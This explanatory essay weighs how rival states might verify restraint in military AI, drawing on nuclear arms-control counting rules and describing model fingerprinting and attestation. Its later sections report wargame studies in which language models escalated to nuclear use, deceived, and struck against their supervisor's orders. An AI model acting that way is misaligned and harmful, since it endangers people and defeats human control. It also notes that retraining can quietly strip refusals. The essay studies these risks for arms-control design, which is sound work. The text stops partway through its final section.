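# Model-level versus system-level verification of restraint in military AI

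## What would it mean to verify that military AI is restrained?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, suggest targets, draft plans and guide weapons. Restraint means a limit on what these systems will do or help with, such as a refusal to plan an unprovoked attack. Verification means checking whether a party you do not trust keeps to an agreed limit. Two rival states that wanted to bind their military AI would need both, because neither has much reason to lower its guard in response to an announced limit it cannot check. They would also have to choose whether their inspectors examine an AI model, a weapon system, or the whole command-and-control pipeline, which is the people, software and procedures that lead from information and orders to the use of force.

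No agreement in force lets states verify restraint in a rival's AI models. States have no binding standards even for how they design, validate or deploy military AI, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues observed in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). Fujimoto and Benz wrote in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that end in catastrophic escalation. A verification regime therefore still has to be designed, and much of its design depends on what inspectors are supposed to inspect.

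### Where a restraint can sit

A model is the file of numerical weights that training produces, not including the software and people around it. Developers restrain a model mostly through training. They describe the behaviour they want in a document called a model specification, then train the model to follow it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of the model's answers guide the training. If the training works, the model refuses when someone asks it to plan a surprise attack.

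In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They use "restraint" for that national strategy, which is broader than a limit on one system, but their distinction between capabilities and propensities also applies to a single system. A guarantee about capabilities means that the AI system cannot do the harmful thing, while a guarantee about propensities means that it would not do it even if it could and its operator asked. A model's refusal gives a rival only a guarantee about propensities. Patell and Guest call reliable refusal an unsolved technical problem, and they add that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo the training that produced it.

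In a weapon system, which is a weapon with its sensors, control software and communication links, a restraint can be mechanical or electronic. For example, a drone's firing circuit can stay open until an operator sends a coded signal, so that the drone does not fire before then, whatever its software has concluded about the target. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes what diplomats usually mean by an autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. The lock removes the last of these steps. The boundary is less firm than this definition suggests, however. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point to loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target to crash into, which may switch between a mode where a human authorises the attack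 and a mode where the AI carries it out. If the lock holds in only one mode, the owner can disable it by changing a setting.

In a pipeline, the restraint is a rule about who must do what before force is used, such as a requirement that a named officer approve every strike. Software may enforce the rule by refusing to pass a plan on without the officer's credentials, or the rule may only be a standing order. Much of the AI in a modern force is used in this part of the process rather than in weapons. The US Department of Defense's plan for linking its sensors and commanders has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act". Fujimoto and Benz place AI at the centre of "make sense", where it organises incoming information and speeds up the commander's decisions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that systems that advise commanders can shape lethal decisions without executing them. These systems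 have no firing circuit to lock, so a restraint on them has to be in the model or in the procedure around it.

### An invented example: State A and State B

Suppose that State A has a strike pipeline with five stages.

1. **Sensor analysis.** Software searches satellite and drone images for vehicles, radars and headquarters.
2. **Target nomination.** Software ranks what it has found and proposes targets.
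3. **Planning.** A restrained language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) turns the proposed targets into strike plans, with a weapon, a route and a time for each. Its developers trained it to refuse to plan an unprovoked attack.
4. **Human approval.** A named officer accepts or rejects each plan.
5. **Weapon release.** The weapon fires only after it receives a signal from the officer's post.

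The pipeline produces 200 strike plans a day when the model handles the planning stage, and 20 when staff officers and older software handle it instead. The states, the pipeline and both numbers are invented.

State B borders A and wants assurance that A will not use this pipeline for a surprise attack. If B demanded that A give up strike planning, A would reply that it needs those 200 plans a day in case B attacks first. A may be sincere, since a plan to destroy a radar station looks much the same in an attack and in a counterattack. So A keeps the capability and offers limits on its use. B will usually find it harder to confirm that A intends to keep to those limits than to confirm that A lacks the capability.

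### Checking a rival and testing one's own equipment

State A's own military will have tested the model before deploying it, to find out whether its plans are sound and whether it refuses lawful orders. The testers have the weights and logs and can contact the engineers, and the commanders who will rely on the system want to hear about its faults.

B has none of this. A decides what B sees, can prepare it beforehand and can swap it afterwards. A test report from A shows B what A has documented, which may not match the system A uses. Fujimoto and Benz observe that current commitments on AI focus on self-verification, and argue that military uses need verification by several parties, with an agreement on which components (weights, code, training data, logs) each side opens to inspection. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), self-reporting by AI developers does not replace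 external oversight and verification. That brief deals with companies under their own governments' laws, and self-reporting is an even weaker substitute between military rivals.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses its title term to mean determining whether a country's AI complies with a treaty. This definition does not specify how sure the checking state must be. For that, the report uses a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, under which verification is effective if a state can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. This standard does not require certainty, and it tolerates small violations.

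In the invented example, the strictness about time matters because of the difference between 200 and 20. Suppose A retrains its model so that it no longer refuses, and uses it to plan an attack. In one day the model writes as many plans as the staff would write in ten. If B's inspectors visit once a week and would recognise such planning when they saw it, they will arrive before the staff could finish ten days' work, but they will most likely miss the model's single day of planning. The same inspection schedule can therefore pass Nitze's test when the staff do the planning and fail it when the model does.

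Technical analysis also cannot settle how much doubt B should accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of the talks in early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate and did not come from seismology. The treaty that the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

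Daley also warns that access which reassures a rival gives it useful information. He is writing about monitoring computing power for AI training, where an inspector who checks the size of a training run may also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips. The problem looks worse for a strike pipeline. To convince B that the approval stage is real, A would have to show who approves strikes, how quickly, and perhaps against what, and B could use each of these facts in a war.

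### Three units and the claims they support

The unit of verification is the thing that inspectors identify, count or test. Each candidate unit supports its own kind of claim.

Inspectors who examine a model can at best establish that *this model refuses*. They put requests to it, record the answers and judge from the sample how it would answer requests they did not try. Their finding covers only one file of weights, so B still has to know that this file is the one running at A's planning stage and that A has no other. Patell and Guest make a similar point about reassurance between states. To be reassured, a rival would have to believe that the powerful AI systems it knows about lack the dangerous capability or propensity, and that there are no powerful systems it does not know about. Both beliefs are hard to check, and even thorough testing of a known model provides no evidence about unknown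 ones. Even if B could settle both, A's staff could still write 20 plans a day.

For a weapon, the claim to verify is that it cannot fire unless a human sends the signal. Inspectors look for any path by which the AI on board could reach the firing controls. The summary of Mittelsteadt's report proposes limiting that search to the subsystems that AI must not control, which it calls verification zones. Such a claim is sturdier than a refusal in one respect, because rewording a request cannot make a circuit close. But if A's leaders order a surprise attack, a human will send the signal and every weapon will work exactly as the inspectors certified. The lock protects B from a machine that starts a war by itself, but not from a decision by A to attack, which was B's worry.

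State B wants assurance that State A's armed forces, by whatever combination of people and software, do not launch unprovoked attacks. Only the whole pipeline can support that claim, because only the pipeline includes the orders, the approvals and the ways around the model. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes today's AI systems as components of larger social and technical systems, and the larger system is what goes to war. But the claim is so broad that one unobserved route from order to weapon defeats it. The evidence for it, such as logs and approval records, also covers only what A has done so far, while B wants to know what A will do next. And an approval stage restrains a force only as far as the approving officer, or whoever commands that officer, is restrained.

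None of the three claims implies another. A could prove to B that its model refuses and that its weapons cannot fire without orders, and still attack using plans its staff wrote. A state could also field a model that will plan anything, yet never attack anyone.

### What states have promised so far

The most prominent recent pledge is about the pipeline. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human's involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The words "major" and "involvement"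 are hard to interpret. An officer in State A who goes through 200 plans in a ten-hour shift is involved in every strike but has only three minutes for each plan.

Two months earlier, the same two governments had agreed on a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel lets either government ask the other what happened, but gives neither a way to check the answer.

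Wider forums have produced less. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended their November 2026 conference without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). At the most recent international summit on responsible military AI, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the closing agreement, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Governments that have said what rules should cover have tended not to favor rules on the model itself. When the UN secretary-general collected opinions on military AI in 2025, many states wanted governance based on how AI is applied and used, not on the technology itself, Bruun and colleagues report.

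Arms control offers precedents for either choice. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) distinguish treaties through which states try to block access to the technology behind a weapon, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from agreements that ban developing, producing and stockpiling the weapon itself but leave the technology open. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear forces, they based their rules on a third object, the launcher, and counted those.

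## Why did nuclear arms control count launchers rather than warheads?

The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other's nuclear warheads, but their first agreement on long-range forces, in 1972, limited launchers. These were the underground silos that held land-based missiles and the launch tubes on submarines. Each side could count the other's launchers from space, but not the warheads, which sat out of sight on top of the missiles. The launcher was a proxy, something observable that the parties count in place of what they want to limit. Over the next forty years, negotiators brought the count closer to the number of actual warheads, but they first needed a way to observe more of the other side's forces each time.

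### What a satellite could count

Before the 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), researchers had worked intensively on ways to check a treaty without access to the other side's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The United States and the Soviet Union settled on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, and wrote them into the agreement's text, *SALT 1*. Silos suit this kind of checking because they take months to dig and cannot be moved. But a photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a study for the research service of the US Congress, attributed the choice of launchers partly to this limit on what either side could monitor.

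SALT I froze the number of launchers. It held the United States to 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618, and it capped both countries' submarine launch tubes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads per missile.

That second omission mattered because of a new technology, multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). A reentry vehicle is the cone that carries a warhead down through the atmosphere, and a missile with MIRVs can send several to separate targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* notes that the United States had not added a strategic missile since 1967 but was fitting MIRVs to the ones it had.

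Lowenthal's figures for 1982 show that the number of warheads could grow so much under a fixed number of launchers that even a correct count of silos and submarine tubes would miss the growth. The United States then had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, or 1,650 warheads. If each of the other 504 silos in the 1972 total held a single-warhead missile, the 1,054 silos held 2,154 warheads, about twice as many as if every missile had carried one. The gap was wider at sea, where 320 Poseidon missiles carried nine or ten warheads each, about 3,000 in all. The Soviet Union's largest missile, the SS-18, could carry up to ten warheads, and its 308 SS-18s carried 2,108 in total.

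### One number for every missile of a type

Warheads are hidden while a missile sits in its silo, but the other side's radars can follow their release during a test flight. The upper stage of a MIRVed missile turns, releases a reentry vehicle, then turns again and releases the next. A state could not easily skip these tests. According to Lowenthal, Harold Brown, then the US defense secretary, told the Senate that a missile needs 20 to 30 of them before its owner can rely on it.

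The second agreement, *SALT II* (1979), used test flights to sort launchers. Under its type rule, if one launcher of a type had been through tests with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, even one that held a single-warhead version. In two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the parties agreed to count every launcher of intercontinental missiles this way, whatever it held. (A treaty on drones could borrow the idea and treat each drone as having the greatest autonomy that its type has shown in tests.)

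SALT II allowed each side up to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, at most 1,320 could be MIRV launchers or bombers with long-range cruise missiles, at most 1,200 could be MIRV launchers, and at most 820 of those could be on land. The treaty also barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type. The maximum was ten for the SS-18, six for the SS-19, and seven for the Minuteman III.

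So a silo with an SS-18 counted as one of the 820 permitted launchers, and an American planner had to assume that it held ten warheads. If the Soviet Union had filled all 820 launchers with its 308 SS-18s, at ten warheads each, and 512 SS-19s, at six each, it could have carried 6,152 warheads. The launcher limit now implied a limit on warheads for such a force, although it was seven and a half times the number of launchers.

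The type rule can also overstate a force. The United States had flight-tested the Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but deployed it with three, and in SALT II it promised to keep it at three. Lowenthal doubted that either side would accept such a promise once arsenals shrank and a little cheating mattered more. In 1982 President Reagan proposed a limit of 2,500 warheads on each side's land-based missiles. The 550 Minuteman IIIs fit under that limit at three warheads each, but counted as 3,850 at seven each. Lowenthal also saw a perverse incentive in the rule, since a country whose missiles all count at their maximum may as well load the maximum.

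Even the maximum number of warheads a missile could carry was open to dispute. Lowenthal notes that reports suggested the SS-18 had rehearsed releasing 14 warheads, although the agreed number was ten. SALT II therefore limited the number of releases a missile could practise, including simulated releases in which no warhead separated. It also banned both sides from encrypting telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test, when doing so would impede verification. The treaty never came into force because the US Senate did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

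The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, START I, kept the type rule but used it to count warheads. The official text, the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them. An accompanying memorandum assigned each existing missile type a fixed number of warheads, and a new type was assigned at least the largest number seen in its tests. For example, the Soviet Union could keep 154 SS-18 heavy missiles with 1,540 attributed warheads, or ten per missile.

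A country that wanted a missile to count for fewer warheads had to change the hardware. For the Minuteman III, the United States had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one. Otherwise, crews could have put the removed warheads back. But counting by attribution also had odd results. After the United States retired its Peacekeeper missile, the empty silos still counted as deployed launchers, as did 96 tubes on submarines that could no longer fire ballistic missiles.

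### Counting what is on the missile

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, replaced the number of warheads attributed to each missile with the number of reentry vehicles actually on it. The *New START Treaty* allows each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the 800 limit was meant to stop either side from keeping spare launchers ready for a rapid expansion.

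New START could count actual warheads because both governments now admitted inspectors. Each side gave the other a list of how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors then arrived at short notice, chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The hosts could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

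Kristensen (2010) gives the quota as ten such inspections a year, plus eight at storage and dismantlement sites. Ten is a small sample, but it would probably expose large-scale cheating. Suppose one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors picked ten missiles at random. The chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent in a year. A state that overloaded only one missile would almost certainly escape detection, but this would not change the military balance.

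Bombers were the exception, because each one counted as a single warhead. Kristensen puts the real load at 6 to 20 weapons, depending on the aircraft. A base with 22 B-52s would count as 22 warheads, although the aircraft could carry 440 at 20 weapons each. He found that under this rule, the 2,100 warheads the United States had deployed in 2010 would count as about 1,650, and Russia's 2,600 as about 1,740. The rule left out roughly 450 American warheads, a fifth of the US total, and 860 Russian warheads, a third of Russia's.

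The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) disputes that the rule simply undercounts weapons. Neither side keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so on a strict reading of "deployed" the correct count is zero and the rule overcounts. Kristensen and the Center agree that the United States wanted to count the weapons at bomber bases and Russia refused. Kristensen says Russia wanted to keep inspectors out of its storage bunkers, which the Center lists as one of several possible reasons. The gap on the American side has since narrowed. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 300 weapons are stored at US bomber bases, so the rule could leave at most that many of them uncounted.

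The four agreements count the same two weapons in very different ways.

| Agreement | One SS-18 in its silo | One heavy bomber |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | 1 launcher | Not counted |
| SALT II (1979) | 1 launcher, also under the MIRV limits | 1 bomber, also under the 1,320 limit if it has long-range cruise missiles |
| START I (1991) | 1 missile and 10 warheads | 1 bomber, plus 10 warheads (US) or 8 (Soviet) if it has long-range cruise missiles, otherwise 1 |
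| New START (2010) | 1 missile and the warheads actually on it | 1 bomber and 1 warhead |

START I counted each of the first 150 American bombers with cruise missiles as carrying 10 warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones as carrying 8. Any additional bomber counted as carrying the number it was equipped for.

These differences make it risky to compare limits across treaties. The State Department's fact sheet *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* gives the new warhead limit as 74 percent lower than START I's, which is correct for a drop from 6,000 to 1,550. But an American bomber with cruise missiles counted as ten warheads under START I and as one under New START, so part of the drop came from the change in counting rules.

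### Telling a banned missile from a permitted one

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, by contrast, required both sides to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres (U.S. State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, 1987). Even one hidden missile would violate this total ban, so inspectors had to be able to identify individual missiles.

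The INF Treaty's ban on the Soviet SS-20 was hard to verify. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, a missile with a range of 10,500 kilometres that the treaty permitted. The deployed SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister on its launch vehicle, and American negotiators argued that the canister might conceal an SS-20. The two missiles could be told apart by their number of warheads, because an SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 carried one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors checked the number.

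Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base of each kind and took benchmark readings, which their Soviet escorts confirmed. On later inspections, inspectors measured only the outside of each canister, while the escorts watched and recorded the same data. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the hosts to open, whatever the readings. That right mattered because inspectors might not have detected an SS-20 carrying only one warhead from a neutron count alone.

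A Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, describes this as the only INF verification measure that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. The measure let inspectors answer a narrow question about a sealed object while learning little else about it. In the invented example, State B would want a similar way to check, without reading the war plans on State A's machine, that the machine is running the agreed planning model.

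### What ended in February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on American or Russian strategic weapons for the first time since 1972. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending the data and notifications used for verification, and the United States responded in kind. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Washington still judged, from its own sensors and intelligence, that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. Remote monitoring can therefore support an estimate of warheads, but, as that wording shows, the estimate is uncertain when nobody can inspect the missiles.

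Both sides can now add warheads without building a launcher. American submarine missiles each carry four or five warheads and have room for eight. Filling every place would add 800 to 900 warheads, though the Federation thinks an increase of 400 to 500 is more realistic, because commanders want some lightly loaded missiles for limited strikes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, expected that the two countries could field hundreds more warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. New START counted the warheads that missiles carried but left many of the empty places intact.

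Diplomacy has produced little since. In September 2025, Moscow had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but New START expired without an agreement, and that day he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What’s Next?*, 2026). *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends the decision not to extend the treaty on the grounds that Russia had already stopped implementing it and that the United States may soon face two nuclear peers, Russia and China.

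Six months after the expiry, the two governments were not discussing the subject, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In Shenzhen in November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). China has resisted Trump's push for a three-way treaty, and one factor is its smaller arsenal, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

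The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that any of the three will admit the others' inspectors soon. One of its analysts has co-written a proposal for a treaty that states would verify with national or commercial satellites. States would count missile launchers and bombers, much as they did in the 1970s.

### Did counting launchers help?

The argument for counting launchers is that arms control could not have started any other way. Lowenthal wrote in 1982 that counting warheads on deployed missiles would require intrusive inspections, which Moscow would probably reject and Washington might too. Launcher limits gave the two sides agreed numbers and some practice in checking each other before either would open a missile for inspection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative credits a series of treaties with helping to cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the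 mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The treaties were not the only cause, since the Cold War also ended during those years.

Critics answer that states compete in whatever a treaty leaves uncounted. SALT I, the usual example, shows only that a freeze on launchers failed to stop the American MIRV programme. The freeze did not cause the programme, which was already under way. Verification also seems not to have been the only obstacle to limiting warheads, since SALT II limited the number on each missile type seven years later and still relied on national technical means.

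The treatment of bombers is clearer evidence of steering. Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States counted the weapons stored at its bomber bases. Kristensen reports that large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles then went from those bases to central storage, leaving only those that fit under the limit. New START counted the aircraft instead, and he concluded that this removed the incentive to limit bomber weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* objected that the rule would let Russia legally deploy hundreds of warheads above the ceiling.

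The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that American negotiators had favoured bombers for about 40 years because bombers take hours to reach their targets and can be called back, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. If a lenient counting rule for bombers leads states to move warheads from missiles to bombers, both sides may be safer. But New START had no separate limit for missiles, and Kristensen pointed out that a state could use the room this rule left under the warhead limit to put more warheads on fast missiles.

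Launcher counts made the early agreements possible, but counting rules also lead states to shift their forces towards whatever counts for less. Negotiators who have to use a proxy should therefore leave uncounted only what they would not mind seeing more of.

### Four tests of a good unit

Nuclear arms control suggests that a unit of verification should be something that inspectors can observe and count, that its owner cannot easily replace unnoticed, and that closely tracks the danger.

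Observing and counting are separate tests because some things can be observed but not counted. For example, analysts can use telemetry to estimate a missile's throw-weight, the total payload it can lift, but only through complex calculations that the other side may dispute. Two analysts who count silos should get the same number if they agree on when a silo begins to exist. Under START I, a silo counted once workers had dug the hole and poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first.

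Negotiators worried throughout about replacement missiles. SALT II banned rapid-reload systems for silos and the storage of spare missiles beside them. START I needed a rule for when a modified missile became a new type, and the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* lists physical thresholds such as a 5 percent change in the diameter of the first stage or a 10 percent change in launch weight. Crossing these thresholds meant changing something that inspectors or satellites could measure.

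Launchers' weakest test was closeness to the danger, since one silo could hold one warhead or ten. Warheads do best on this test, but in 1972 they failed the first because no one outside the owner's forces could see them. No unit in these treaties passed all four tests by itself, which is why New START limited launchers, missiles and warheads together.

An AI model would be a worse unit to count than a silo on at least three of the tests. Satellites cannot see a file of weights, and its owner can copy it in minutes or retrain it with no outwardly visible change. Counting models would also repeat the MIRV problem. If State A ran ten copies of its planning model on ten times the hardware, it would produce 2,000 strike plans a day instead of 200, and State B would still count one model. This is one reason some proposals count computing power instead. However, inspectors can test a model with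 questions and study its outputs, which they could never do with a sealed missile.

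## What can inspectors learn by testing a model?

A model is far easier to examine than a missile. Inspectors could never fire the other side's SS-18s, and New START allowed only ten warhead inspections a year. But State A can copy its planning model exactly, so a test of the copy is as good as a test of the original, and inspectors can send the copy thousands of requests in a day. A model is also easier to define than the system around it, because a file of weights has a definite length and content, while two states could argue for months about where a command-and-control pipeline begins.

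With more work on secure hardware, inspectors could probably prove which model is running on a machine. It is much harder to predict from a model's answers in a test how it would answer in a war.

### From agreed scenarios to attestation

In the invented example, State B wants to know whether the model at State A's planning stage refuses to plan an unprovoked attack. The two states could find out in four steps.

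1. **Agree on the scenarios.** They settle which kinds of request the model must refuse and which it must accept. Pairs of requests work well here. Both requests in a pair describe the same radar station and the same weapons, but in one of them B has already attacked. The model should plan that strike and refuse the other. A model that refused both would satisfy B, but A would never use it.
2. **Fix the model.** A runs the weights, and the software around them, through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that produces the same one. A gives B this fingerprint. Only then does B choose its exact questions, because A could otherwise train the model to refuse those questions and no others.
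3. **Test a copy.** On a computer that both sides trust, the inspectors confirm the copy's fingerprint, put B's requests to it and record the answers.
4. **Attest the model in service.** Attestation is technical proof that a particular piece of software is the one running on a machine. B sends A's machine a new random number. Protected hardware in the machine computes the fingerprint of whatever it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key. B checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one from step 2. The random number stops A from replaying an old reply.

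B then knows which model the machine is running without having read any of A's war plans.

A model's fingerprint changes with any change to its weights, however trivial. START I set physical thresholds for when a modified missile counted as a new type. Nobody can set such a threshold for weights, because a little retraining can remove a model's refusals while leaving the rest of its behaviour much the same. Inspectors therefore need to test every new version.

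To fit a model onto a drone or a field computer, engineers often compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945, and found that performance dropped severely when the weights were cut to four bits. Small models built for such devices violated the laws of war at rates approaching 70 percent, while the leading commercial models mostly complied. Inspectors who test the full model in a data centre therefore learn little about the compressed copy on a drone.

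### How much of this can states do now?

Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat this problem as one of three verification goals in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They see three difficulties: testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and using tests that measure what they should.

For the first two, they point to trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's data hidden from the other. Nvidia already sells AI chips with a version of this. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of the whole procedure soon, but doubted that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-funded state. That doubt matters a great deal because A owns the machine, and if its engineers extracted the chip's secret key, they could sign any fingerprint they liked.

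Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre, count its chips and install cameras depend less on data from the chips themselves. The neutral computer in step 3 is a separate problem, because A must believe that B cannot steal the weights from it, and B must believe that A has not tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

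They think that with a few years of substantial effort, developers could probably make current AI systems follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. They think this may be extremely difficult for much more capable systems.

A passed test does not show whether the inspected state has other models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the computing that a state declares and checking that it has no undeclared computing. For the declared part, inspectors confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the state claims, and that the test results are correct. For the undeclared part, they account for everything the known data centres do, then look for hidden ones.

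Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

States could start on the last three with little preparation. The first three depend on technology that in many cases nobody has yet built or tried to break. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around them until research makes substantial progress. But they found a plausible approach to every technical obstacle they identified, so they conclude that states could eventually verify such rules.

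Their scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and deliberately excludes smaller ones. This makes sense for rules on the most advanced general models, which need that much computing, but it fits military models less well. Software that finds radars in satellite images, or fills in a strike plan from a fixed template, does not need a general model's range of abilities, so a small model may be enough. If A trained a specialised planner on a few dozen chips, the scheme would miss it, and B would go on testing the large model that A had declared.

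### How models have behaved in simulated crises

B's inspectors could adapt scenarios from existing research, because researchers have been testing language models in simulated crises for several years. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model, interact for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times.

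All five models escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps. In the scenario that began without conflict, GPT-4 took no nuclear actions, and 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear. The share was 7 percent for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. So training can add a good deal of restraint.

A year later, *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models acting as autonomous agents. Fujimoto and Benz, who discuss both studies, report that models in the second one deceived and took catastrophic actions without being told to, and launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not reduce these risks.

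The studies from 2026 use more recent models and seem at first to disagree sharply. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match it. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

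By contrast, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found that models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

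Part of this gap comes from what each study counts. Payne counted a game as nuclear if the model used nuclear weapons at least once, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 percent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). That is well short of 64 percent, so the rest of the gap must come from the models or from the design of the game.

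League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the design of the game. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and the players avoided war, even in a second version that gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only in a third version, where one side had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson present this as a hypothesis, because they ran each version only a few times and their setup differed from Payne's in more than one way. If they are right, model-level verification would be less informative, because a rate of escalation would describe a model together with an objective, and A would choose the objective in a war.

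### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose B's inspectors put 3,000 requests for an unprovoked attack to A's model, and it refuses all of them. This is encouraging, but it does not mean that the model always refuses.

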